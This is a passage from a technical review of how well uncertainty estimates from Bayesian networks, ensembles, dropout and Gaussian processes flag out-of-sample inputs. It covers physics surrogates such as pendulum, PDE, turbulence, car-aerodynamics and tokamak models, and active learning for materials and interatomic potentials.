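Researchers have since tried to recover more of the posterior with a reasonable amount of computation. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) note in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that samplers that save computation by using small batches of data often produce sets of weights that are too similar. They write each weight matrix as a product of several matrices, which makes the sampler explore more widely, and report better robustness on out-of-sample images. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep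 Ensembles* (2025) tests ensembles whose members are themselves approximate Bayesian networks. These did better out-of-sample than ordinary deep ensembles, but large ordinary ensembles generally matched or beat them in-sample.

### When Bayesian networks stay confident

Even networks sampled with HMC don't disagree on every unfamiliar input. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues, 2021) trained classifiers on two small clusters of points in a plane. Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian network trained with HMC were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes, so they were confident in many regions far from both clusters. A Gaussian process was uncertain far from the data.

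They repeated the test with handwritten zeros and ones, using mixtures of the form

t·(image of a one) + (1 − t)·(image of a zero)

with t running from −1 to 2. All the methods were uncertain near t = 0.5, where the two digits overlap. Outside the range from 0 to 1, the mixtures no longer lie between the two images, but dropout and both Bayesian networks (HMC and mean-field) were confident again. Only the Gaussian process flagged these inputs.

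The dead-pixel argument explains why the HMC result differs from the scatter on corrupted digits. A pixel that is black in both images stays black in the mixture, and two pixels that are equal in each image stay equal. More generally, the mixture satisfies every linear dependency that all the training images satisfy, because its two coefficients add up to 1. The weight combinations that kept their prior therefore have no effect. Exact Bayesian inference can give a strong warning when an input leaves the flat subspace that contains the training data, but little or none when the input moves far away within that subspace.

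Dropout's uncertainty did rise on some unfamiliar inputs. It averaged 0.02 for ones and 0.04 for zeros, but between 0.33 and 0.50 for each of the digits 2 to 9, which were absent from the training data. On CIFAR-100 photographs, however, a dropout network trained on CIFAR-10 still made many confident predictions. Liu and colleagues prove that the Gaussian process's two class probabilities approach 50% as an input's measured similarity to the training data falls to zero. This does not help if the similarity measure wrongly rates a strange input as familiar.

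### Uncertainty that shrinks as networks grow

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that larger networks had lower epistemic uncertainty, even though they would be expected to have more because they can fit the same data in more ways. They trained dropout networks and ensembles of ten networks, varying the width of the hidden layers and the number of training images. They measured epistemic uncertainty by the usual entropy split, which reflects disagreement among predictions.

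On MNIST, uncertainty fell as the networks grew, for any given amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with few training images, where it had been expected to peak. Larger networks were generally more accurate than smaller ones trained on the same images, so lower accuracy doesn't explain these results.

Fellaji and Pennerath also tested whether the epistemic uncertainty of networks trained on CIFAR-10 could distinguish house-number images from in-sample photographs. Detection was worse than chance for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot of data. It worked well for large networks trained on a lot of data, which is closer to how people usually train image classifiers.

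Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes an explanation based on dividing many networks into groups and treating each group's average prediction as one member of a new ensemble. As the groups grow, their averages become more alike, and the disagreement between them falls to zero. Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Larger groups disagreed less on house-number images and became slightly worse at detecting them as out-of-sample.

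In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5 between members' errors, a large ensemble's spread and error were both 0.71. Replacing each member with the average of 16 networks cuts the variance of the members' individual errors from 0.5 to 0.5/16. The spread falls to 0.18 while the shared error stays at 0.71, so the error is now four times the spread, although the predictions are no worse.

Kirsch hypothesises that a wide network does something similar internally, by averaging over many units that would disagree if one could query them separately. To test this, he took a single wide network trained on MNIST and selected ten overlapping sub-networks that differed as much as possible while still fitting the training data. They disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks. This is consistent with the hypothesis but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't prove it. Selecting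 sub-networks for their differences also made disagreement more likely.

Lower uncertainty doesn't always make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. In Kirsch's own MNIST tests, wider networks had lower epistemic uncertainty on both familiar and unfamiliar images, yet they separated the two slightly better. Ranking inputs by uncertainty might therefore work just as well with a wider network, but a user who treats uncertainty as the size of the likely error, or keeps a threshold chosen for a smaller network, would miss more of the unfamiliar inputs.

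## Physics surrogates: when the uncertainty did and did not widen

Ranking inputs by uncertainty is easier than predicting how large the errors will be. In physics, researchers can often measure the errors directly, because a formula or a slow numerical solver gives the true answer well outside the training range. The radiation experiment tested five methods this way, and all of them failed. Results on other physics problems have been more mixed.

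### Measuring gravity with a pendulum

Students often estimate gravitational acceleration, g, by timing a pendulum. For small swings,

g = 4π²L/T²

where L is the pendulum's length and T is the time it takes to swing back and forth once. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, trained networks to estimate g from 13 simulated measurements: the pendulum's mass, its largest angle, its length and ten noisy readings of T. They compared a deep ensemble, a Bayesian neural network with an approximate posterior, and a version of Monte Carlo dropout that learns how often to switch units off.

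In the training data, g ranged from 5 to 15 m/s² and the lengths from 0.2 to 0.8 m. One test raised g above 15 and kept the lengths in range. Every method's predictions stopped near 15. For a true value of 24, such a prediction is off by about 9 m/s², but the epistemic uncertainty was only about 0.5 m/s² or less. By the usual rules for combining errors, typical noise in the readings adds roughly 1 m/s² of uncertainty, so the prediction error is still about eight standard deviations.

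A range check on each measurement would not catch most of these inputs. A length of 0.6 m and a period of 1.0 s each occur in the training data, but never together, because that pair implies a g of 23.7 m/s².

Another test raised the lengths to as much as 1.6 m and adjusted the periods so that g stayed between 5 and 15. Caldeira and Nord plotted actual coverage against stated coverage and measured the area between that curve and the ideal line, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible.

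| | 0.2–0.8 m (training range) | 0.8–1.2 m | 1.2–1.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.055 |
| Bayesian network | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.011 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

All three methods understated their errors at the greatest lengths, but the ensemble did so only slightly. Dropout had the best calibration in-sample and the worst out-of-sample. Its learned dropout rates had fallen below 1 in 10,000, so almost every pass through the network gave the same answer. That is reasonable in-sample, because 90,000 examples of a simple task leave little uncertainty there.

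The ensemble probably did so much better in the length test because the right answers were still values that its members had learned to produce. When g rose above 15, all the members were wrong in the same direction, so their spread could not reveal the error.

Caldeira and Nord also found that when the noise in the training readings varied only between 1% and 5%, all three methods gave every pendulum the same relative uncertainty, however noisy its readings were. Ordinary calibration tests can miss this failure, because a constant uncertainty can look excellent on a calibration plot if it is right on average. When the training noise ranged up to 20%, the correlation between the estimated aleatoric uncertainty and the correct one rose from 0 to between 0.76 and 0.84.

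### Networks that solve differential equations

Unlike the pendulum networks, which produced a single number, neural operators take the settings of a differential equation and return its whole solution. *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs* (Mouli, Maddix and colleagues, 2024) studied them on equations for the spread of heat, flow through a porous material, and the Stefan problem, whose solution has a sharp moving front. Each network was trained on 400 solved examples.

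For the heat equation, the diffusivity, which controls how fast heat spreads, ranged from 1 to 5 in training and from 7 to 8 in the hardest test. A Bayesian last layer, a variance output and Monte Carlo dropout all gave narrow bands that missed the true solution. An ensemble of ten networks gave a band of three standard deviations that contained it.

Results on the Stefan problem suggest why the ensemble worked. Outside the training range, a network with a Bayesian last layer predicted a large oscillation that doesn't exist, and the oscillation's location changed with the random seed. An ensemble's members disagree when their errors differ like this, but not when they share an error, as the pendulum networks did. Mouli and colleagues also examined the internal representations of the ensemble for the heat equation. The members represented even familiar inputs differently, but their last layers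 mapped these representations to nearly the same output. For unfamiliar inputs, the differences remained in the output.

To compute their main score, Mouli and colleagues multiply all of a model's error bars by whatever factor makes them cover 95% of its errors, then measure how closely the rescaled error bars match the errors. A score near 0 is good, and a score of 1 or more means that the uncertainty doesn't indicate where the errors are large. On the heat equation, the ensemble scored about 0.05 and the other methods about 0.8. Because of the rescaling, a model could have error bars ten times too narrow and still score 0. The ensemble's low score therefore shows that its error bars were wider where its errors were larger, but not that they were wide enough.

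Training and running ten networks uses up much of the time that a surrogate is meant to save. Mouli and colleagues therefore designed a cheaper model, DiverseNO, which is a single network with several separate last layers, or heads. Each head makes its own prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty. Training minimises

average error of the heads − λ × average squared distance between the heads' weights

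where λ sets how strongly training pushes the heads apart. The error term favours heads that give the same correct answers on the training examples. To satisfy both terms, the heads must differ mainly in ways that have little effect on those examples.

Suppose the heads receive two features from the earlier layers, and the second feature is zero for every training input. A head with weights 1 and 3 then makes the same training predictions as a head with weights 1 and −3. For a new input with features 1 and 0.5, the heads predict 2.5 and −0.5. Dead pixels have a similar effect in Bayesian neural networks, except that the weights on those pixels keep random values from the prior, while here the loss pushes the weights apart.

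Users can't choose λ by in-sample error alone, because that criterion favours no diversity. Mouli and colleagues took the largest λ that kept in-sample validation error within 10% of the best they found. They call the 10% threshold arbitrary, and the uncertainty scores kept improving as λ rose, so a user can give up more in-sample accuracy to get better uncertainty estimates.

DiverseNO scored 2 to 70 times better than the three single-network methods and about as well as the full ensemble. On the porous-material equation, its squared error was 49–80% lower than the ensemble's for a similar amount of computation. But its heads share all the earlier layers, so if those layers give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, the heads' predictions for it will agree.

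Mouli and colleagues also used the uncertainty to correct predictions. Their equations conserve a total, such as the amount of heat, so they adjusted each predicted solution to make its total correct, with the largest changes where the variance was highest. If a total is 3 units too high and three points have variances of 1, 1 and 4, the method subtracts 0.5, 0.5 and 2.

The correction removed false dips from DiverseNO's solutions to the Stefan problem. When the uncertainty was in the wrong place, the correction made the solutions worse. With the Bayesian last layer, it changed a part of the solution that was already accurate and left the false dip in place. With the variance output, it increased the squared error by 1,300% on one of the two harder equations, even for a small shift.

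### Gaussian processes and distance from the data

A Gaussian process does not need separate networks to disagree. It starts from a prior in which the function's value at every input has the same standard deviation, σ, and values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated. A common choice for the covariance between the values at inputs x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−|x − x′|²/(2ℓ²))

where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. After training, the variance of the prediction at a new input x* is

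σ² − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k

The vector k holds the covariances between x* and each training input, the matrix K holds those among the training inputs, σₙ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The subtracted term is the reduction in variance due to the training data. Far from all the data, every entry of k approaches zero, so the variance returns to its prior value, σ², and the prediction returns to the prior mean, which is usually zero.

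With a single noise-free training example at distance d, the variance is

σ²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

The standard deviation is therefore zero at the example itself, 0.80σ at one length scale and 0.99σ at two. Beyond that it hardly changes.

The variance formula doesn't include the training outcomes. They affect the width only through σ, ℓ and σₙ, which researchers usually fit to the same training data. The width therefore measures how far an input is from the data, and it would be the same whether or not the function changed abruptly outside the training range. The width also can't exceed its prior value. If the fit gives σ = 1 with a prior mean of zero, and the true function reaches 6 outside the training range, the miss is six standard deviations no matter how far away the input is.

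*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) compared Gaussian processes with neural networks as surrogates for a known turbulence closure. Most simulations of turbulent flow can't resolve the smallest eddies, so they use an approximate formula, called a closure, for the eddies' effect. This closure has two inputs, which describe how the flow deforms and rotates, and it switches between expressions depending on the sign of a quantity D. The researchers trained the surrogates on inputs from one side of that switch and tested them on both sides.

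The table gives the root-mean-square error and the same kind of miscalibration area as in the pendulum study, for which 0 is perfect.

| | Error, trained on D ≥ 0 | Miscalibration | Error, trained on D ≤ 0 | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.018 | 0.36 | 0.028 | 0.29 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.038 | 0.14 | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| Approximate Bayesian network | 0.028 | 0.11 | 0.082 | 0.13 |
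| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.49 | 0.059 | 0.44 |

The exact Gaussian process made the most accurate predictions in both tests, although its error was roughly 800 to 1,300 times what it was when the training data covered the whole range. Grogan and colleagues still rate the deep ensemble as the best method for uncertainty, because it had the best negative log-likelihood in both tests and was much better calibrated than the Gaussian process.

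A user who mainly wants a warning might rank the ensemble and the Gaussian process differently, because an error bar that is too wide only leads to unnecessary use of the original closure, while one that is too narrow lets a bad prediction through. In the test with training data from D ≥ 0, Grogan and colleagues found the ensemble overconfident in the unfamiliar region, where the Gaussian process gave more robust estimates. They suspect that the Gaussian process was underconfident where its errors were small, which counts against it in the scores because these seem to combine familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

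With training data from D ≤ 0, the largest errors were not at the inputs furthest from the data. The Gaussian process's uncertainty still rose with distance, as its formula implies. The ensemble's uncertainty followed the pattern of the errors more closely, but it was still too low at the border of the training data, where users may be least likely to expect problems.

Exact Gaussian processes also need far more computation. Their covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of training inputs, so 80,000 examples require 6.4 billion entries. An approximation based on 1,000 representative points had about twice the exact version's error in the test where the training data came from D ≤ 0.

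### Detecting an unfamiliar input without knowing the error

For large surrogates, engineers can put an approximate Gaussian process at the end of a neural network and measure distance between the network's features. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues tested this at NVIDIA on surrogates for computer-aided engineering in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026). They trained networks to predict the air pressure and friction on fastback cars, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and tested them on notchbacks and estate cars.

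The error in pressure rose on estate cars for every method, and the uncertainty rose much less:

| | Increase in error | Increase in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process on learned features | 24% | 4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 18% | 3% |
| Deep ensemble | 35% | 11% |

Multiplying all the error bars by a constant can't close this gap, because it leaves the percentages in the last column unchanged. It can still make the intervals usable if the shift is mild. Tangsali and colleagues fitted such constants on separate fastbacks, which raised the coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals on estate cars from 67% to 94.7%, averaged over pressure and friction.

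Rescaling the uncertainty estimates failed in a test on aircraft wing sections. The models had trained on angles to the oncoming air between about −2.5° and 12.5°, and the test extended this range by about 2.5° at each end. After rescaling on familiar angles, the errors at the new angles were, by root mean square, 4.7 times as large as stated for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times as large for dropout. Dropout's smaller ratio is little advantage, because its predictions were already less accurate in-sample and so had less room to deteriorate.

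Yet the Gaussian process was good at recognising the new angles. Its epistemic uncertainty was higher for a random unfamiliar case than for a random familiar one 91% of the time. An alarm based on this uncertainty would have worked fairly well, even though the error bars were far too narrow.

Such an alarm depends on the network's features. As Tangsali and colleagues point out, if the network gives a new shape features close to those of the training shapes, the Gaussian process won't widen its error bar, because the width depends on that distance. On notchbacks, every method detected the change at about chance level. This did little harm, since the pressure errors were only 4–5% higher than on fastbacks.

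*Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, 2026) reports another way for an ensemble to fail. The surrogate it tests predicts a flow at the molecular scale. One network compresses the flow into a few numbers and reconstructs it, and a second predicts how those numbers change over time. For the compressing network alone, an ensemble detected three kinds of unfamiliar data with AUC scores of 0.95 to 1.00, but for the full model the scores fell to between 0.54 and 0.72.

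The likely cause is that all the second networks had trained with the same compressing network, but the ensemble paired them with different ones. Mismatched pairs can disagree on familiar flows too, and the disagreement is then weak evidence that an input is new.

The Gaussian process scored at least 0.998 throughout, but Ebert and colleagues had chosen its settings partly to separate these unfamiliar datasets from the familiar one. It also rated a simple, steady flow between two plates as more unfamiliar than random noise. The researchers warn that Gaussian processes may flag flows as unfamiliar even when a surrogate can predict them well.

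### From one fusion machine to another

A tokamak holds a hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field. A tall, narrow plasma can start to drift up or down, and the control system needs to know how quickly the drift will grow. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that predicts this growth rate in 35 milliseconds, while the solver takes three minutes. The network was trained on data from experiments on the Alcator C-Mod tokamak and from simulated plasmas for SPARC, a newer tokamak.

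The spread of a five-member ensemble rose with distance from the centre of the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean that the two always rise together). This is evidence that the ensemble responded to unfamiliar inputs, but not that its spread was large enough to cover its errors. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the solver's answer for 94.1% of C-Mod plasmas, 92.3% of SPARC plasmas and 88.7% of SPARC plasmas with extreme shapes or pressures. The miss rate in the extreme group was therefore 11.3%, more than twice the intended 5%.

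Kumar and colleagues call this extreme group the extrapolation region. The solver calculated the growth rates used as true answers there. Nobody had measured them on SPARC, so the results leave out any error in the solver. The group also seems to lie near the edge of the training data rather than beyond it, because the simulated library that supplied the training examples includes similar shapes.

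A version trained only on C-Mod faced a clearer shift. On SPARC plasmas, its average error was 18.7 per second and its average spread was 24.3, compared with 8.1 and 7.6 for the version trained on both machines. If errors follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 24.3 implies an average error of 19.4, so the wider spread was about right on average. An alarm set at twice the usual spread flagged 67% of the plasmas, up from 12%. However, Kumar and colleagues restricted this test to SPARC plasmas whose overall properties overlapped with C-Mod's, so it tested a new machine but not a new range of plasmas.

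The remaining failures could still matter to a control system. With the threshold for a strong response set at a growth rate of 100 per second, the version trained on both machines missed 5.8% of the SPARC plasmas above it. In 11% of those misses, or about one in 160 of the fast-growing cases, the uncertainty was not clearly raised either. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the surrogate can't be the only safety barrier.

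### When the warning was useful

An ensemble gave a useful warning when its members agreed on familiar inputs and made different mistakes on unfamiliar ones. Training data can confirm that the members agree on familiar inputs, but not that their mistakes will differ on unfamiliar ones. If a solver exists, a few runs beyond the training range can test whether they do. If the error triples there while the spread of the members' predictions grows by only 10%, the members are making much the same mistake.

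For a Gaussian process's uncertainty to cover its errors on new inputs, its distance measure must separate those inputs from the training data, and its prior must be wide enough for the errors. In the wing test, the distance measure separated the new inputs, but the prior was too narrow.

An uncertainty estimate also has to suit the decision it informs. An engineer choosing which cases to send to the solver needs only a good ranking by uncertainty. In the fusion study, the quarter of test cases with the smallest spread had an average error of 3.1 per second, compared with 18.3 for the quarter with the largest. Tangsali and colleagues reported a more modest benefit from ranking cars by uncertainty.

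Good error bars at individual points don't guarantee an error bar of the right size on a final engineering quantity. Tangsali and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in a car's drag in two ways. The first treated the ensemble's uncertainty at each point on the surface as independent, and the second computed the drag separately from each member's whole prediction. The second gave an uncertainty 15 to 22 times as large, because the members differed over whole regions of the car and those differences did not cancel.

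## Materials discovery: calibration that does not carry over to new materials

Materials scientists often use a model's uncertainty estimates to choose which materials to test next, a procedure known as active learning. They train a model on the data they have and use it to predict the properties of many untested materials. They then measure or calculate the true values for the materials with the widest error bars, add the results to the training data, retrain the model, and repeat. They expect data on these materials to improve the model most because its predictions for them are the least certain. If the uncertainty estimates are poor, the scientists pay for experiments that barely improve the model, while materials it gets badly wrong may go untested because their error bars are narrow.

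*When Active Learning Fails* (Dale, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether choosing materials by uncertainty works better than choosing them at random, and whether correcting the error bars first helps.

### Leaving out an element

Dale and colleagues used a database of more than 70,000 crystals with properties from quantum calculations. They predicted formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) and bandgap (the energy an electron needs before it can carry current). They also studied the solubility of small molecules, but the active-learning results below are for the crystals.

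They created out-of-sample data by removing either every compound containing fluorine (1,087) or every compound containing iron (817) and training on the rest. Earlier work had shown that their main model, a graph neural network called ALIGNN, generalised badly to fluorine and well to iron, so they used iron as a control. The table gives the average absolute error of single networks.

| | Familiar compounds | Left-out compounds |
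|---|---|---|
| Formation energy without fluorine, eV per atom | 0.036 | 1.091 |
| Formation energy without iron, eV per atom | 0.037 | 0.064 |
| Bandgap without fluorine, eV | 0.137 | 1.244 |
| Bandgap without iron, eV | 0.155 | 0.171 |

The network's error in formation energy was 30 times as large for fluorine compounds as for familiar ones, but less than twice as large for iron compounds. However, its R² for the bandgap of iron compounds fell from 0.92 to 0.03, which is hardly better than guessing their average bandgap every time.

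The first uncertainty estimate was the spread of five networks with different random seeds. For the second, Dale and colleagues took one trained network, shifted its weights in two directions, kept the versions whose loss stayed below a limit, and drew further networks from a normal distribution fitted to those versions' weights. They also tested two decision-tree models, a random forest and XGBoost, and used the disagreement between them as the uncertainty.

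The five networks' predictions of formation energy varied more for fluorine compounds than for familiar compounds, but the error bars were still too short to reach the true values. The single-network method gave longer error bars that came closer to the true values, but they were needlessly long for familiar compounds because the limit on the loss allowed much worse versions of the network.

### How recalibration works

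Recalibration corrects a model's error bars and leaves its predictions alone. It has four steps:

1. Run the trained model on held-back examples with known true values, and record the error e and the stated standard deviation σ for each.
2. Choose a type of rule for turning σ into a corrected value.
3. Adjust the rule until the corrected values match the recorded errors.
4. Apply the finished rule to every new prediction.

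The simplest rule multiplies every σ by the same factor s. Under the Gaussian negative log-likelihood from the first section, the best choice is

s² = average of e²/σ²

so if errors are typically twice as large as stated, s is 2. Dale and colleagues used a slightly more flexible rule, aσ + b, fitted with the same loss. They also trained a small neural network that takes a prediction and its σ and outputs a corrected σ. A third option, isotonic regression, fits any curve that never falls as σ rises.

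All these rules learn how stated uncertainty relates to error on familiar materials, but the relation may differ for new ones. Suppose two models predict formation energies in eV per atom, and their errors follow a bell curve. On familiar compounds, model A is overconfident and needs s = 2, while model B is underconfident and needs s = 0.5.

| | Stated standard deviation | Actual standard deviation of errors | Coverage of 95% intervals before recalibration | Coverage after |
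|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, familiar compounds | 0.02 | 0.04 | 67% | 95% |
| Model A, new compounds | 0.05 | 0.50 | 16% | 31% |
| Model B, familiar compounds | 0.08 | 0.04 | over 99% | 95% |
| Model B, new compounds | 0.25 | 0.25 | 95% | 67% |

Recalibration corrects the in-sample coverage of both models. Model A's error bars for new compounds would need to be 10 times wider, so their coverage stays poor even after recalibration. Model B's error bars were already right for new compounds, and recalibration makes them too narrow. Neither problem shows up when the models are tested on the held-back familiar compounds.

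Dale and colleagues fitted their corrections on familiar compounds and applied them to the ones they had left out. In the formation-energy task that left out fluorine compounds, the neural correction reduced in-sample miscalibration to almost zero, but the linear correction carried over slightly better to the fluorine compounds. The other tasks showed no consistent pattern. Some corrections improved calibration in-sample but worsened it out-of-sample, and others did the reverse.

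### Choosing by uncertainty or at random

For the active-learning test, Dale and colleagues set aside 20% of the left-out compounds to measure the error and treated the rest as a pool of candidates. They added between 5% and 100% of the pool to the original training data, choosing either the most uncertain compounds or random ones. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. For fluorine, 5% of the pool was only 43 compounds.

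The error in formation energy fell from about 0.3 to 0.06 eV per atom as fluorine compounds were added to the training data. But until 20% of the pool had been added, random selection did as well as the uncertainty methods or better. Active learning is supposed to help most at this stage, because few new compounds have known values. The single-network method did not beat random selection until about half the pool had been added. For the bandgaps of fluorine compounds, no ALIGNN uncertainty estimate beat random selection, with or without recalibration.

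The results for iron were slightly better. Selecting by the spread of the five networks' predictions gave lower average errors than random selection for both properties, but the differences were within the variation between repeats. With the tree models, random selection was at least as good for formation energy, whichever element was missing. For the bandgaps of iron compounds, selecting by uncertainty did better once 20% of the pool was in use.

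Poor scaling can't explain these results, although the paper's full title suggests that uncalibrated uncertainty might be the problem. If a is positive, the linear correction aσ + b keeps the compounds in the same order, so the same ones are still the most uncertain. This is why the correction made almost no difference to the learning curves. Either the ranking was poor, or the most uncertain compounds were not the most useful ones to learn from. For example, they may have been so alike that labelling all of them taught the network little more than labelling a few, whereas a random sample covers the whole pool.

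The test was also hard for uncertainty estimates because every candidate contained fluorine, the missing element. The ensemble's spread showed that fluorine compounds as a group were unlike the training data, but this did not help in choosing between them. It might have helped if the pool had also included compounds similar to the training data.

### Two shapes of one molecule

Garain, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning*. Part of their study concerns a learned interatomic potential, a model that predicts the energy of atoms from their positions. The force on each atom follows from how the energy changes as the atom moves. Such models replace density functional theory (DFT), a quantum calculation that is too slow for large or long simulations.

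Garain and colleagues used a dataset of 120,000 shapes of acrolein, a molecule of eight atoms. Acrolein has two main forms, trans and cis, and twisting about a bond turns one into the other. They trained an ensemble of eight networks on 45,000 trans shapes and tested it on cis shapes and on shapes in between. The ensemble's uncertainty was higher for these unfamiliar shapes and rose strongly with the error, so it was a good way to rank predictions by their likely error. But the error bars on the forces were much too wide.

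Garain and colleagues then used the error bars to decide which shapes still needed a quantum calculation. They counted a shape as reliable if two standard deviations of its force came to less than 10 kcal/mol per ångström (one ten-billionth of a metre). Only 3 shapes passed with the original error bars. After isotonic regression, 4,546 passed, and 61 of those had errors above the threshold.

In a single round of active learning, retraining the model on all 10,045 shapes from a region of high uncertainty reduced its energy error on a separate set of unfamiliar shapes from 3.03 to 0.26 kcal/mol. Retraining without the 4,546 shapes that now counted as reliable gave an error of 0.23 kcal/mol with 45% fewer new training examples.

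Rescaling matters here because the threshold is fixed. Halving every error bar can remove thousands of materials from the list, whereas it would not change a list of the 100 most uncertain materials. Rescaling also reduces the number of calculations only if the original error bars were too wide, since correcting an overconfident model would add calculations.

One correction could work for both familiar and unfamiliar shapes because the force error bars were about equally wrong for both. The calibration error was 0.37 for both the held-back trans shapes and the in-between shapes. The fitted scale factor was 0.208, so the error bars were almost five times too wide. If the error bars for a new material had been about right, as with model B, the same factor would have shrunk them to about a fifth of the right width.

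The excess width probably comes from the choice of networks. The eight differed in size, learning rate and type of unit. Garain's slides for a 2024 talk, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification in Chemical Modeling*, list their force errors as ranging from 0.6 to 3.1 kcal/mol per ångström. Networks that differ this much in accuracy disagree even on familiar shapes. Garain and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold also for ensembles whose networks differ only in random seed, but such ensembles of potentials have often been overconfident on unfamiliar structures.

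The Barbatti Group, the Marseille laboratory behind the study, describes the acrolein data on its website as "a more out-of-distribution setting". This is fair compared with the study's other dataset, where the test was in-sample. The model's error of 3.03 kcal/mol was also well above the 0.05 to 0.41 kcal/mol listed for the individual networks in Garain's slides. But every test shape contained the same eight atoms as the training shapes, and many test shapes were close to training shapes. On the 4,546 shapes left out of retraining, the original model's energy error was only 0.13 kcal/mol. Much of the saving therefore came from recognising shapes the model already handled well.

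The fluorine compounds lay much further from their training data. Their error of 1.09 eV per atom is about 25 kcal/mol per atom, compared with about 0.4 for acrolein. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different energies, but the gap is very large.

The acrolein experiment also lacks the comparison with random selection that Dale and colleagues made. A random 5,499 of the 10,045 shapes might have worked equally well, since neighbouring shapes of one small molecule contain much the same information. Recalibration has had other successes in chemistry. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* describes a study of molecular energies that included a check on out-of-sample molecules and in which isotonic regression improved the uncertainty estimates.

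### When forces between atoms are wrong

Errors in an interatomic potential can accumulate during a simulation, which uses the predicted forces to move the atoms and then predicts new forces from their new positions. A wrong force can push the atoms into an arrangement even less like the training data. In *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, Kahle and Zipoli (2021) found that ensembles were often overconfident on out-of-sample structures and needed calibration for each material and type of network. In *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*, Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of a newer type of network on structures that included surfaces and crystals with defects. The uncertainty estimates were again generally too low and a poor guide to the size of the errors.

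In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tracked the error and the spread of the ensembles' predictions as a material moved steadily away from the training data. They trained potentials on 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene (a single layer of graphite). They built four ensembles of 100 models each, one from resampled training data, one from dropout, one from different starting weights, and one from snapshots of a single network taken during its training. In-sample, the average uncertainty was similar to the average error for all four, although the resampled ensemble was often overconfident about forces.

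They then stretched and compressed perfect crystals by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with DFT. For graphene and graphite, the error bars contained the DFT values near the normal spacing, but under strong compression or stretching the error often grew faster than the uncertainty. When the researchers extended the range to 20%, the uncertainty levelled off or even fell while the error kept rising. SchNet, a graph neural network, also stayed overconfident, and its uncertainty sometimes levelled off too.

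Diamond was the worst case, with most of the DFT values outside the error bars. Stretching a diamond crystal should raise its energy, but the predicted energy leveled off, with little disagreement among the models. The training data included hundreds of diamond structures, so checking only the material's name would not have revealed the problem. But those structures came from simulations at 300 to 900 K, and their atomic environments hardly overlapped with those in the perfect crystals.

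Kurniawan and colleagues suspected that their models' outputs were too similar far from the data because the networks' units level off for large inputs. The units had levelled off under extreme compression, where uncertainty was low, but also near the normal spacing, so this can't be the whole explanation. Switching off more units in the dropout ensemble widened its error bars, but at a dropout rate of 80% the network could no longer learn the energy curve.

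Spread can be a weak guide to error even without such an extreme shift. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) tested an ensemble of four potentials on 3.76 million held-out molecules and found a rank correlation of only 0.23 between spread and energy error. They called a prediction reliable if its error was below 1.64 kcal/mol, which was true of 60% of the molecules. Labelling the half with the smaller spread as reliable and the rest as unreliable was right 57.6% of the time, less often than calling every prediction reliable. The comparison is a little harsh, because a rule that must label exactly half the molecules reliable can't exceed 90% accuracy. An uninformative rule of that kind would score 50%, so the spread contained some information, but not much.

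Mehdi and colleagues did better with a small classifier that uses one potential's internal features to predict whether its error is above or below the limit. The classifier was right 71.6% of the time, and 93.2% of the time on the 24% of molecules where it was at least 90% confident. Like recalibration, it is trained on known errors, and Mehdi and colleagues expect it to do worse on chemical environments absent from the training data. They leave to future work both forces and a true out-of-sample test, such as training without heavy halogens and then testing on them.

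Some shared errors can be measured on the training data. If a potential is too simple to fit all its training examples at once, even its best parameters leave errors on them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) builds an ensemble to represent this kind of error. In tests on properties such as defects and energy barriers, the ensemble identified individual predictions with high uncertainty and captured the average size of the errors. This approach has less training error to measure when a flexible network fits all its training examples well and fails only elsewhere.

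A study of forces gives a clearer example of ensemble spread identifying bad predictions. In *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?*, Lortaraprasert, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026) tested whether one uncertainty threshold works for both small and large simulations. They trained ensembles on perfect crystals of a nickel-aluminium compound and tested them on perfect crystals and crystals with a missing atom. In small simulations, the highest uncertainty of any atom clearly distinguished the perfect crystals from the defective ones. In large simulations it no longer did, because the highest uncertainty in a perfect crystal rose with the number of atoms.

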